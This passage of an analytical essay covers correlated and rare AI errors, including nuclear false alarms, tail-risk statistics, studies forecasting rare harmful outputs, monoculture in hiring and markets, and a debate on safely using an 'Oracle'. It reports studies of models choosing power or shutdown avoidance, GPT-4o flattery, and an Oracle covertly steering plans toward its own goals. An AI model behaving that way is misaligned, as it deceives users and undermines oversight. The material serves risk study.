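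The later mistakes might also share a cause. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the incidents, argued that officials might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. To use invented numbers, suppose a false alarm has to get past three checks. In calm times each check misses 1 false alarm in 100, so all three miss 1 in a million. In a crisis each misses 1 in 5, so all three miss 1 in 125. If 5% of false alarms happen during a crisis, about 1 in 2,500 gets through overall, which is 400 times the rate in calm times. A record from mostly calm years could easily fail to show this difference.

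The errors of June 1980 were also easier to recognise because the numbers were random and inconsistent, which gave the officers two of their three clues. The 1979 alarm was harder to recognise because it came from a simulation of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the early scepticism about it to low tensions between the two countries and to the radar sites, which detected no missiles. A language model's mistake in summarising warning data would probably be closer to the 1979 case, since these models usually write plausibly even when they are wrong.

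### When there is less time to check

These checks left less time to decide whether to retaliate. A missile fired from the Soviet Union would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. According to Gates, Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, and the new satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning could use up half that time.

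One part of the American response was already close to automatic. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. He did so both times, even on 6 June, when NORAD was trying to reproduce a known fault. The false report therefore led to action where a rule tied that action directly to the display. This caused little harm because crews can switch their engines off again. Afterwards, SAC told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data.

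Automation doesn't have to remove such checks. Software can compare satellite and radar data in far less than a second, and a rule that both must show an attack would probably have stopped all the alarms described here. But automated checks can also be faulty, as the software that NORAD installed after 3 June was when it failed three days later. Such a check also covers only what its designers anticipated. Petrov's argument about five missiles depended on a view of how wars start, which is hard to write into a rule.

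A stricter check also makes people more likely to react too late to a real attack. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning. The Soviet Union, which feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, later built a partly automated system called Perimeter. If it detected conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country. A false satellite warning alone would not have met those conditions, but few people were left to catch any other error.

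The Predictor in Scientist AI would only report probabilities, but a government could either discuss them for a day or connect them to equipment that responds in seconds. If it connects them to equipment, it can no longer rely on people to catch an error in time, and safety depends on independent data and on whether anyone can reverse the action.

### Why past averages mislead

No false alarm has started a nuclear war, so the average damage from false alarms has been close to zero, but that average is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose each of the 147 possible threats had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of war. The chance of getting through those eighteen months without a war would still have been 98.5%. At the same rate of alarms, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be about 39%.

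This is what makes harm with a fat tail hard to judge from experience. A simple model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event causes more than x units of harm is

P(harm > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest harm counted and α, the exponent, determines how quickly worse events become rarer. When α is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all the harm. With an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% of events cause about 66% of the harm. With an exponent of 3, they cause about 5%.

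| Harm, measured in multiples of the smallest event | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median event | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Average event | 11 | 1.5 |
| Level that 1 event in 100 exceeds | 66 | 4.6 |
| Level that 1 event in 10,000 exceeds | 4,300 | 22 |

A record of 100 past incidents has a 37% chance of including none from the worst 1% of all incidents. If the exponent is 3, missing them hardly matters, because the expected average of the record is only about 4% below the true average. If the exponent is 1.1, the expected average of a record without them is 3.8, about a third of the true average of 11. With this exponent, a single 1-in-10,000 event in the record raises its average by at least 43.

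Harm has a limit, since no event can hurt more people than exist. But a high limit doesn't much reduce the share of harm caused by the worst events. If the worst possible event is a million times as bad as the smallest and the exponent is 1.1, the worst 1% of events still cause about 56% of the harm.

The exponent for harms from AI outputs is unknown, and it probably differs between uses. A wrong recipe can at worst poison a family, so the harm has a low ceiling, unlike the harm from an error in a missile warning system. Even good records would leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 comparable incidents that followed a Pareto distribution exactly, an estimated exponent of 1.1 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. At 1.3, the worst 1% of incidents would cause about 35% of the harm. At 0.9, the average harm would keep growing as more incidents were recorded, until whatever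 ceiling exists on the harm stopped the growth.

### Forecasting rare failures before release

Developers can't wait for rare failures to happen and then count them. A failure that occurs once in a billion answers will almost certainly not show up in a test of 1,000 questions. In a billion independent answers, the chance that it occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

If each answer independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, a billion answers will produce one failure on average. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, and it rises to 95% with three billion answers. People already send language models billions of queries every day.

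*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. The method relies on the fact that a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. That request's failure probability p would then be 1 in 1,000, which a tester who sees only one refusal would miss.

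The researchers estimate p for every query in the test, convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

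Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst query has a p of 1 in 1,000. A tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −ln p from 9.21 to 6.91, or to 75% of its value. If that trend continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.89. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst query in the test.

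Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one specific harmful text.

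Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

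The researchers also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has shown no failure yet.

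The first step, estimating p for each query, can take a great deal of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the amount needed by using importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

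Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered one with probability 1 in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of an answer. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability of a harmful answer. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

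Angell and colleagues tried this on five fairly small open models with 313 harmful requests. They also drew 10,000 answers per request from each original model to check their estimates. Those answers showed how much people can miss when they check only one answer per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
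| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed that wording can matter a lot. One request about spreading prejudice had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but the chance rose to 19% when another AI model rephrased the request without trying to trick Phi-4. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the many wordings real users will choose.

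Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy. The second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and because the split was random, many requests probably had versions in both groups. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, but never beyond deployments 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Both approaches also rely on queries after release resembling those in the test, and they may not when users find new uses for a model or deliberately look for weaknesses.

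### How often a failure happens and how much damage it does

These methods forecast how often a model will give a certain kind of answer, but not how much damage that answer will do. A wrong date for a public holiday and a false report of a missile launch may each occur once in a billion answers, but they don't carry the same risk.

Testers can't tell how much damage an output would do by studying the output alone. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year. Even a perfect forecast of that rate would not have shown whether a fault would coincide with a crisis, who would see the result or what their instructions were. Those circumstances could determine whether the same false "200" was a nuisance or a disaster.

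A developer or user can make failures rarer or limit what each one can set off. NORAD tried to make them rarer by changing its test messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, that should have prevented a repeat of June 1980. But in 1985 GAO found that NORAD was still producing false reports. SAC's new instruction to compare sources limited the effect of a false report, so it would work against faults nobody had found yet.

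The value of such limits depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose a rule caps the damage from any failure at 100 times that of the smallest one. If the tail exponent is 1.1, the rule affects only about 0.6% of failures but reduces the total harm by 57%, whereas halving the number of failures would reduce it by 50%. If the exponent is 3, the rule reduces the total by less than 0.01%.

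## Models that make the same mistakes

Checking a warning against a second source, as SAC's duty officer had to do after June 1980, helps only if the two sources don't fail together. NORAD's faulty chip could corrupt the displays, but it couldn't affect what the radars detected. Someone who doubts an AI model's answer can likewise check it against one or more other models. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

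### How much averaging helps

Suppose N sources estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [(1 − ρ) / N + ρ]

To see why, split each error into a part that all the sources share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The separate parts are independent, so they partly cancel, and averaging divides their variance by N. The shared part is the same number every time, so averaging leaves it as it was. Since N independent sources would have an average error with variance σ²/N, the correlated sources are worth

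N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 sources | Worth of 10 | Worth of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Averaging three independent sources reduces the typical error by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three sources reduces it by only 8%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than about 12%. Even with a correlation of 0.05, a million sources reduce the error no more than 20 independent ones would. The formula covers only the scatter of the errors, and averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the sources share.

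### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. It compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

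On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, models actually agreed 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that among people who get a question wrong, 70% choose one wrong answer, 20% another and 10% the last. Two of them answering independently will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). So part of the agreement between models probably comes from the questions and would also appear among human test-takers, whom the study didn't include. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Whatever its cause, the agreement can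 still mislead a user who takes it as confirmation.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Models with the same basic architecture also agreed more often. Even after the researchers allowed for these similarities, more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 14 points more often than two average models did. On the larger one, the difference was about 5 points.

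This weakens safeguards in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the rest, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it scored models less accurate than itself too highly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two related dangers for companies that run several AI agents together. Agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and agents that review each other's work may reinforce an error until it looks like a consensus.

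### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for every question, and its error was that estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The correlation was about the same after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

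Spiro concludes that the three models, from three competing companies, amount to a single noisy oracle. By the formula, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes share the randomness of those outcomes. If two people both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin, their errors correlate perfectly, yet neither has made a mistake. Now suppose every event has a true probability of 30% or 70%, and two forecasters are each off by 20 points, up or down at random and independently of each other. The randomness of the outcomes contributes 0.21 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecaster's own mistakes contribute 0.04. The errors have a correlation of 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, even though the mistakes are independent.

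Spiro's figures are enough for a rough correction. The combined forecast of the website's users had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If nobody could have done better than the users, the unpredictability of the outcomes accounts for about half of the variance in the models' errors. Removing that part leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' mistakes, which would make three models worth about 1.5 independent ones and any number worth at most about 1.9. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the models lacking the same information rather than making the same misjudgements, since the users could follow the news while the models got only each question's title and background. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research and not from these 568 questions.

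The models also had a common lean. On average they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Shared errors do the most damage if people adopt them. To test whether people had, Spiro compared the users' combined forecasts before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, on 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts had moved towards the models' later estimates, but they had also moved towards the truth. After controlling for the movement towards the truth, the coefficient for the models' influence was 0.023 (p = 0.36). Taken literally, that means the users moved about a quarter of a point towards a model whose estimate was ten points away from theirs.

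This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with one three times as large. People who forecast as a hobby, and who beat the models by a wide margin, are also the least likely to copy them. Human and model errors may also be linked because models learned these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the users already tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though the comparison covered only five topics.

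### More capable models and more similar trades

A different kind of test also supports the finding that more accurate models are more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario, estimated how strongly the trades responded to the price gap, and subtracted that response. They then correlated what was left between the two models in each of the 21 pairs.

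The correlation was higher for pairs of models with higher average scores on general tests of ability. Ability was a significant predictor whichever of two tests was used, but having the same provider was not. The variance of the residuals was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for an average over an unlimited number of models. By this measure, averaging any number of these models reduces the variance no more than averaging about two independent models would.

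What remains after subtracting the response to the price gap isn't necessarily error. If two capable models both read an analyst's report sensibly, their trades will correlate for a good reason. It is also safer to conclude that ability predicts similarity than that the provider is irrelevant, because the result about providers rests on very little data. The researchers list two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues had far more pairs on their leaderboards and found that the company does matter.

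Ross and colleagues then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, copies of a single AI model made up some share of the traders, and the others bought and sold at random. After every round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling, divided by the number of traders.

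When the models had an accurate estimate of the true value, the price stayed closer to that value as they controlled more of the traders. Their correlation did no harm here because they were all correct. When all the traders were AI models, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In another version, every trader that used a model also received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The price gap grew with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the gap in a market of only random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but with the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The models rank in the opposite order on tests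 of ability, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The random traders read nothing, so nothing could mislead them. The experiment had no human group, and human traders who read the same eight comments might have done just as badly. The researchers also wrote the comments to mislead, so the influence was deliberate. But the models would have made the same errors if a news agency had made an honest mistake that every trader read, and then nothing would have been steering the price away from the truth.

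### What several vendors can protect against

Buying models from several companies helps a bank or government guard against errors that one company introduces, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It helps much less against errors that competing products share, such as the four chatbots' preference for the same two Dutch political parties.

Ross and colleagues divide the unexplained part of a model's behaviour into a component shared within its model family, a component shared by all models because they receive the same information, and a component unique to that model. If these account for 30%, 30% and 40% of the variance, averaging a large number of agents from one family removes only the last component and leaves 60%. Dividing the agents equally among three families leaves 40%, and among ten, 33%. The bank can't get below 30% without giving the models different information,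 however many vendors it uses.

The calculation assumes that families share only the information they receive. If vendors train on much the same text, the families also share some of the family component, and buying from several vendors helps even less. The market simulation doesn't test this, because each run contained only one kind of model.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether several models trained on the same dataset could avoid all failing on the same person. For simple yes-or-no classifiers, they found that the answer depends on the cause of the failure. Training involves random choices, and if an error comes from an unlucky choice, retraining with different ones can correct it. In favourable cases, the chance that all the models fail on the same person then shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

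If an error comes from a gap in the data, retraining on the same data doesn't help. Suppose 1 in 1,000 qualified job applicants has an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on it may then reject such applicants. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. A company that buys five models trained on the same sample of 1,000 still faces the 37% chance, so it would do better to spend the money on a larger sample.

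### The Flash Crash

Simulated markets are simple, but trading programs also contributed to a real crash. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures. According to the quoted passages, the crash began when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

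High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts at first, then began trading them back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for one 14-second period, when they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. Heavy volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here it came largely from the same contracts changing hands. A program that sold in proportion to volume would respond by selling more.

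By then, standing offers to buy these futures had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The futures' price stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Individual shares kept falling for some minutes because investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

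The selling program was meant to sell, and the high-frequency programs were meant to make money. Neither purpose required a crash, so the crash was an undirected effect, though it came from software that did act on the world. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithms with similar rules starting to act alike. The official explanation only partly supports them, because it starts with one unusually large order.

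Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together with slower traders who also bought and resold within the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Each firm was presumably sensible to limit its holdings, but because they all kept to low limits, none was left to buy when the others stopped.

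The five-second pause worked, and the indices closed only about 3% down, which could be taken as evidence that unaimed errors are correctable. But the pause worked because the exchange had set it up in advance and because a futures market can stop for five seconds without harming anyone.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

In the market with misleading commentary, the shared information was wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

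In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own interviewer or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top applicant left on its list.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one applicant is outstanding and all the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's interviewer has a 50% chance of ranking her first, independently of the other firm's interviewer. The algorithm has a 70% chance of ranking her first. A ranking that misses her puts her at a random place in a list so long that neither firm is likely to reach her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

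| The other firm uses | Chance with own interviewer | Chance with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its interviewer | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| The algorithm | 32.5% | 35% |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both will choose it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their interviewers. The chance that anyone hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because two interviewers give the firms two separate chances to notice her and a shared algorithm gives them only one.

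Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for interviewers of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves both worse off.

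In the example, a shared algorithm does this only if its accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, a firm does better to keep its interviewer when the other firm has adopted the algorithm. Above it, everyone is better off sharing the algorithm than using two interviewers. A steadily improving algorithm would pass through the harmful range.

Kim and colleagues simulated a larger version with real résumés, job descriptions and language models. In one test, up to 20 firms offered the same job and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter, and 75% would have received none. Some of the applicants every model rejected may have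 been unsuitable.

When each firm could hire only one person, the results were more favourable to shared models. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts, but they did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their higher accuracy more than made up for it. Successful applicants also got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because an applicant one firm wanted usually had offers from others too. Sharing a model also reduced the disadvantage of sending only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

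### Whether a shared model is still better than varied human judgement

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the best theoretical reply to the worry about shared algorithms. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The 2026 paper proves that in this kind of hiring model, when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice.

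The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose for themselves. If firms that hire earlier have already taken people worth at least half of the best total, the firms have secured half. If not, people worth more than half are still available when the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement get their turns. Those firms could expect to do at least that well by switching to the advice they would use in that arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

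In the example with one outstanding applicant, the loss is smaller than the limit. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its interviewer, which gives an 85% chance that one of them hires her. If both firms use the algorithm, the chance is 70%, which is 82% of the best possible chance.

The proof assumes that each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, given where it ranks the others. A strong systematic bias against some group breaks this assumption, so the proof is reassuring about shared errors only when they have no such bias. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit gets worse as the bias increases, and that there is no limit when the bias is arbitrarily strong.

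People's errors aren't independent either. Doctors, for example, learn from the same textbooks. If human errors have a correlation of 0.2, a group of any size is at most as accurate as five independent judges. To beat a large group, a model's typical error must still be less than 45% of an individual's. The website's users in Spiro's study beat all three models, which dated from 2024 and 2025.

But this comparison matters only where something combines the judgements, such as a price, a vote or a committee. A patient usually sees one doctor, so a model that is right more often than that doctor is an improvement for her, even if it makes the same mistakes with all its other patients.

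Whether a shared model is also better for society depends on how harm adds up. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same new kind of case. The doctors at each hospital have an independent 3% chance of getting it wrong, while a shared model has a 1% chance of getting it wrong at every hospital. The expected number of hospitals in error is 30 with the doctors and 10 with the model. If each error harms one patient and no harm makes another worse, the model causes a third as much expected harm.

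Errors can make each other worse, for example when every hospital that errs orders the same scarce drug. If the total harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the expected harm is about 930 units with the doctors and 10,000 with the model. Almost all the model's expected harm comes from a single event that happens once in a hundred such cases, as in the calculation about a shared flaw in the Scientist AI Predictor. A hospital that compared the model's record with its own doctors' would see only that the model was wrong less often.

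## What the cases have in common and how far the harm can be corrected

If 1,000 hospitals discovered that their shared model was making the same mistake everywhere, they could replace it, and the model would do nothing to stop them. This is the best remaining argument that unaimed errors are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The table compares the errors found so far.

| | Writing assistants | Dutch voting advice | GPT-4o update | False missile alarms | Models' shared mistakes |
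|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Probably shared training text | Unclear | Rewards for pleasing users | A simulation, a faulty chip, probably sunlight | Partly similar data and design |
| Does it repeat? | Yes, usually in one direction | Yes | Yes, across conversations | The chip's error did, three days later | Yes |
| Do other systems share it? | Most of the nine models | All four chatbots | 11 models flatter users to some degree | No, radars showed no attack | Yes |
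| Worst harm shown | Posts that misstate the writer's view | Wrong advice in tests | Replies that encouraged delusions | Bomber crews started their engines | Wrong answers graded as right |
| Worst harm only argued for | A lasting shift in public opinion | A different election result | Widespread mental health crises, some fatal | Nuclear war | Many institutions failing at once |
| How people found it | Researchers scored edited texts | A regulator ran tests | Users complained | Officers checked other sensors | Researchers compared answers |
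| Did anyone fix it? | No known general fix | Mostly not, by March 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the update, but milder flattery remained | Officers ended each alert, but other false reports followed | No |

The errors that spread most widely have done fairly little proven harm. The false alarms could have done the most harm, but they were also the easiest to check, because the radars didn't share the error. How quickly an error was corrected depended largely on how obvious it was. Anyone could see that a soggy cereal cafe was a bad business idea, but it took 200 voter profiles per party to reveal the bias in voting advice.

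The table can include only errors that somebody found, so it is weak evidence of how often unaimed errors get corrected. But a catastrophe would be hard to miss, and none of these errors caused one.

### The argument that there is no adversary

Repairs reduce the risk from an unaimed error roughly in proportion to the number of faults they remove. They may not reduce the risk from an adversary much until they remove the last fault, because an adversary can look for those that remain, as a burglar who finds the front door locked will try a window. Suppose one of a system's 1,000 possible answers would be disastrous. The risk is 0.1% if the system picks at random and close to 100% if it is steering toward that answer.

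Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, turned this intuition into a procedure. His post on LessWrong imagines an "Oracle" that is very good at solving problems but may choose solutions that also serve a purpose of its own. Let S be the set of all solutions that are good enough, and D the dangerous ones among them. The user randomly picks a rule that accepts only one possible solution in m, and the Oracle has to find a solution that passes. Then

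P(any dangerous solution passes) ≤ |D| / m

P(no good-enough solution passes) < m / |S|

As an invented example, suppose there are 10¹² good-enough solutions, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and m is 10⁸. The chance that any dangerous solution passes is at most 1 in 100,000. About 10,000 good-enough solutions should pass, and the chance that none do is below 1 in 10,000. The Oracle may still have a harmful goal, but it almost certainly has no dangerous solution to offer.

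This works only if dangerous solutions are rare. Fischer explained in the comments that he assumed an output would be dangerous only if something had specifically chosen it to serve a goal different from the user's, at least when the user's goal was not too ambitious. That is very close to claiming that only aimed influence is dangerous.

Gwern, who had argued that tools will lose out to agents, attacked this assumption in the comments under *How to safely use an optimizer*. He thought Fischer had overlooked what a plan might leave out. In his example, a company asks an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer, checks it thoroughly and finds nothing suspicious. The company follows the plan and stores the results in a database, but nobody sets a password. Strangers copy the Oracle from the backups, strip out its safety training and put it online. The Oracle could have predicted this, but didn't mention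 it because passwords had nothing to do with curing cancer.

Gwern thinks secure plans are rare. Fischer's filter can't help with a common fault because it removes safe and unsafe plans alike. If 30% of the good-enough plans in the example had such a fault, about 3,000 of the 10,000 plans that passed would have it too.

Gwern also argued that when unsafe plans are common, even a trace of bad intent does a lot of damage. He imagined an Oracle that used a single two-way choice to pick the less secure database. Another commenter objected that the filter would let the Oracle choose only between whichever two plans had passed, not which detail to change. If the same 30% of passing plans led to a leak, an Oracle that wanted one could get it 51% of the time, compared with 30% for an Oracle that picked at random, so removing its aim would help but leave most of the risk.

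Fischer replied that if the Oracle's answers serve only the user's goal, "you've basically gotten rid of the superintelligent adversary in your threat model". He thought the remaining problem, ordinary security against people and accidents, was much easier. The company could keep the Oracle off the internet and carry out its plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people would once have expected developers to keep language models off the internet too, and that "an Oracle which is simply neutral is still default dangerous". Fischer completely agreed, and said that his method did not solve the problem of getting everyone to be careful.

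So both accepted that removing the aim is useful but not enough. Gwern's example depends on people copying the Oracle and misusing it, so it isn't entirely an accident. In another commenter's example, which is entirely accidental, someone hands the Wright brothers a modern helicopter and they crash it because nobody has taught them to fly one.

### AI as normal technology

Fischer's confidence about ordinary accidents depends on whether people and institutions can deal with them. In the Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people and institutions generally can. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

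Part of their evidence is that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a health-software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict the disease from its treatment. Nothing was steering the tool, and people could discover the error by comparing its predictions with which patients turned out to have sepsis.

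Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish companies that deploy unsafe products. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict.

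Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. Market forces didn't make recommendation algorithms serve the public well, and regulators were slow to act. A car crash is easy to trace to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about which social problems the algorithms caused. Biased voting advice and slanted editing seem closer to social media than to car crashes. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to missile warnings.

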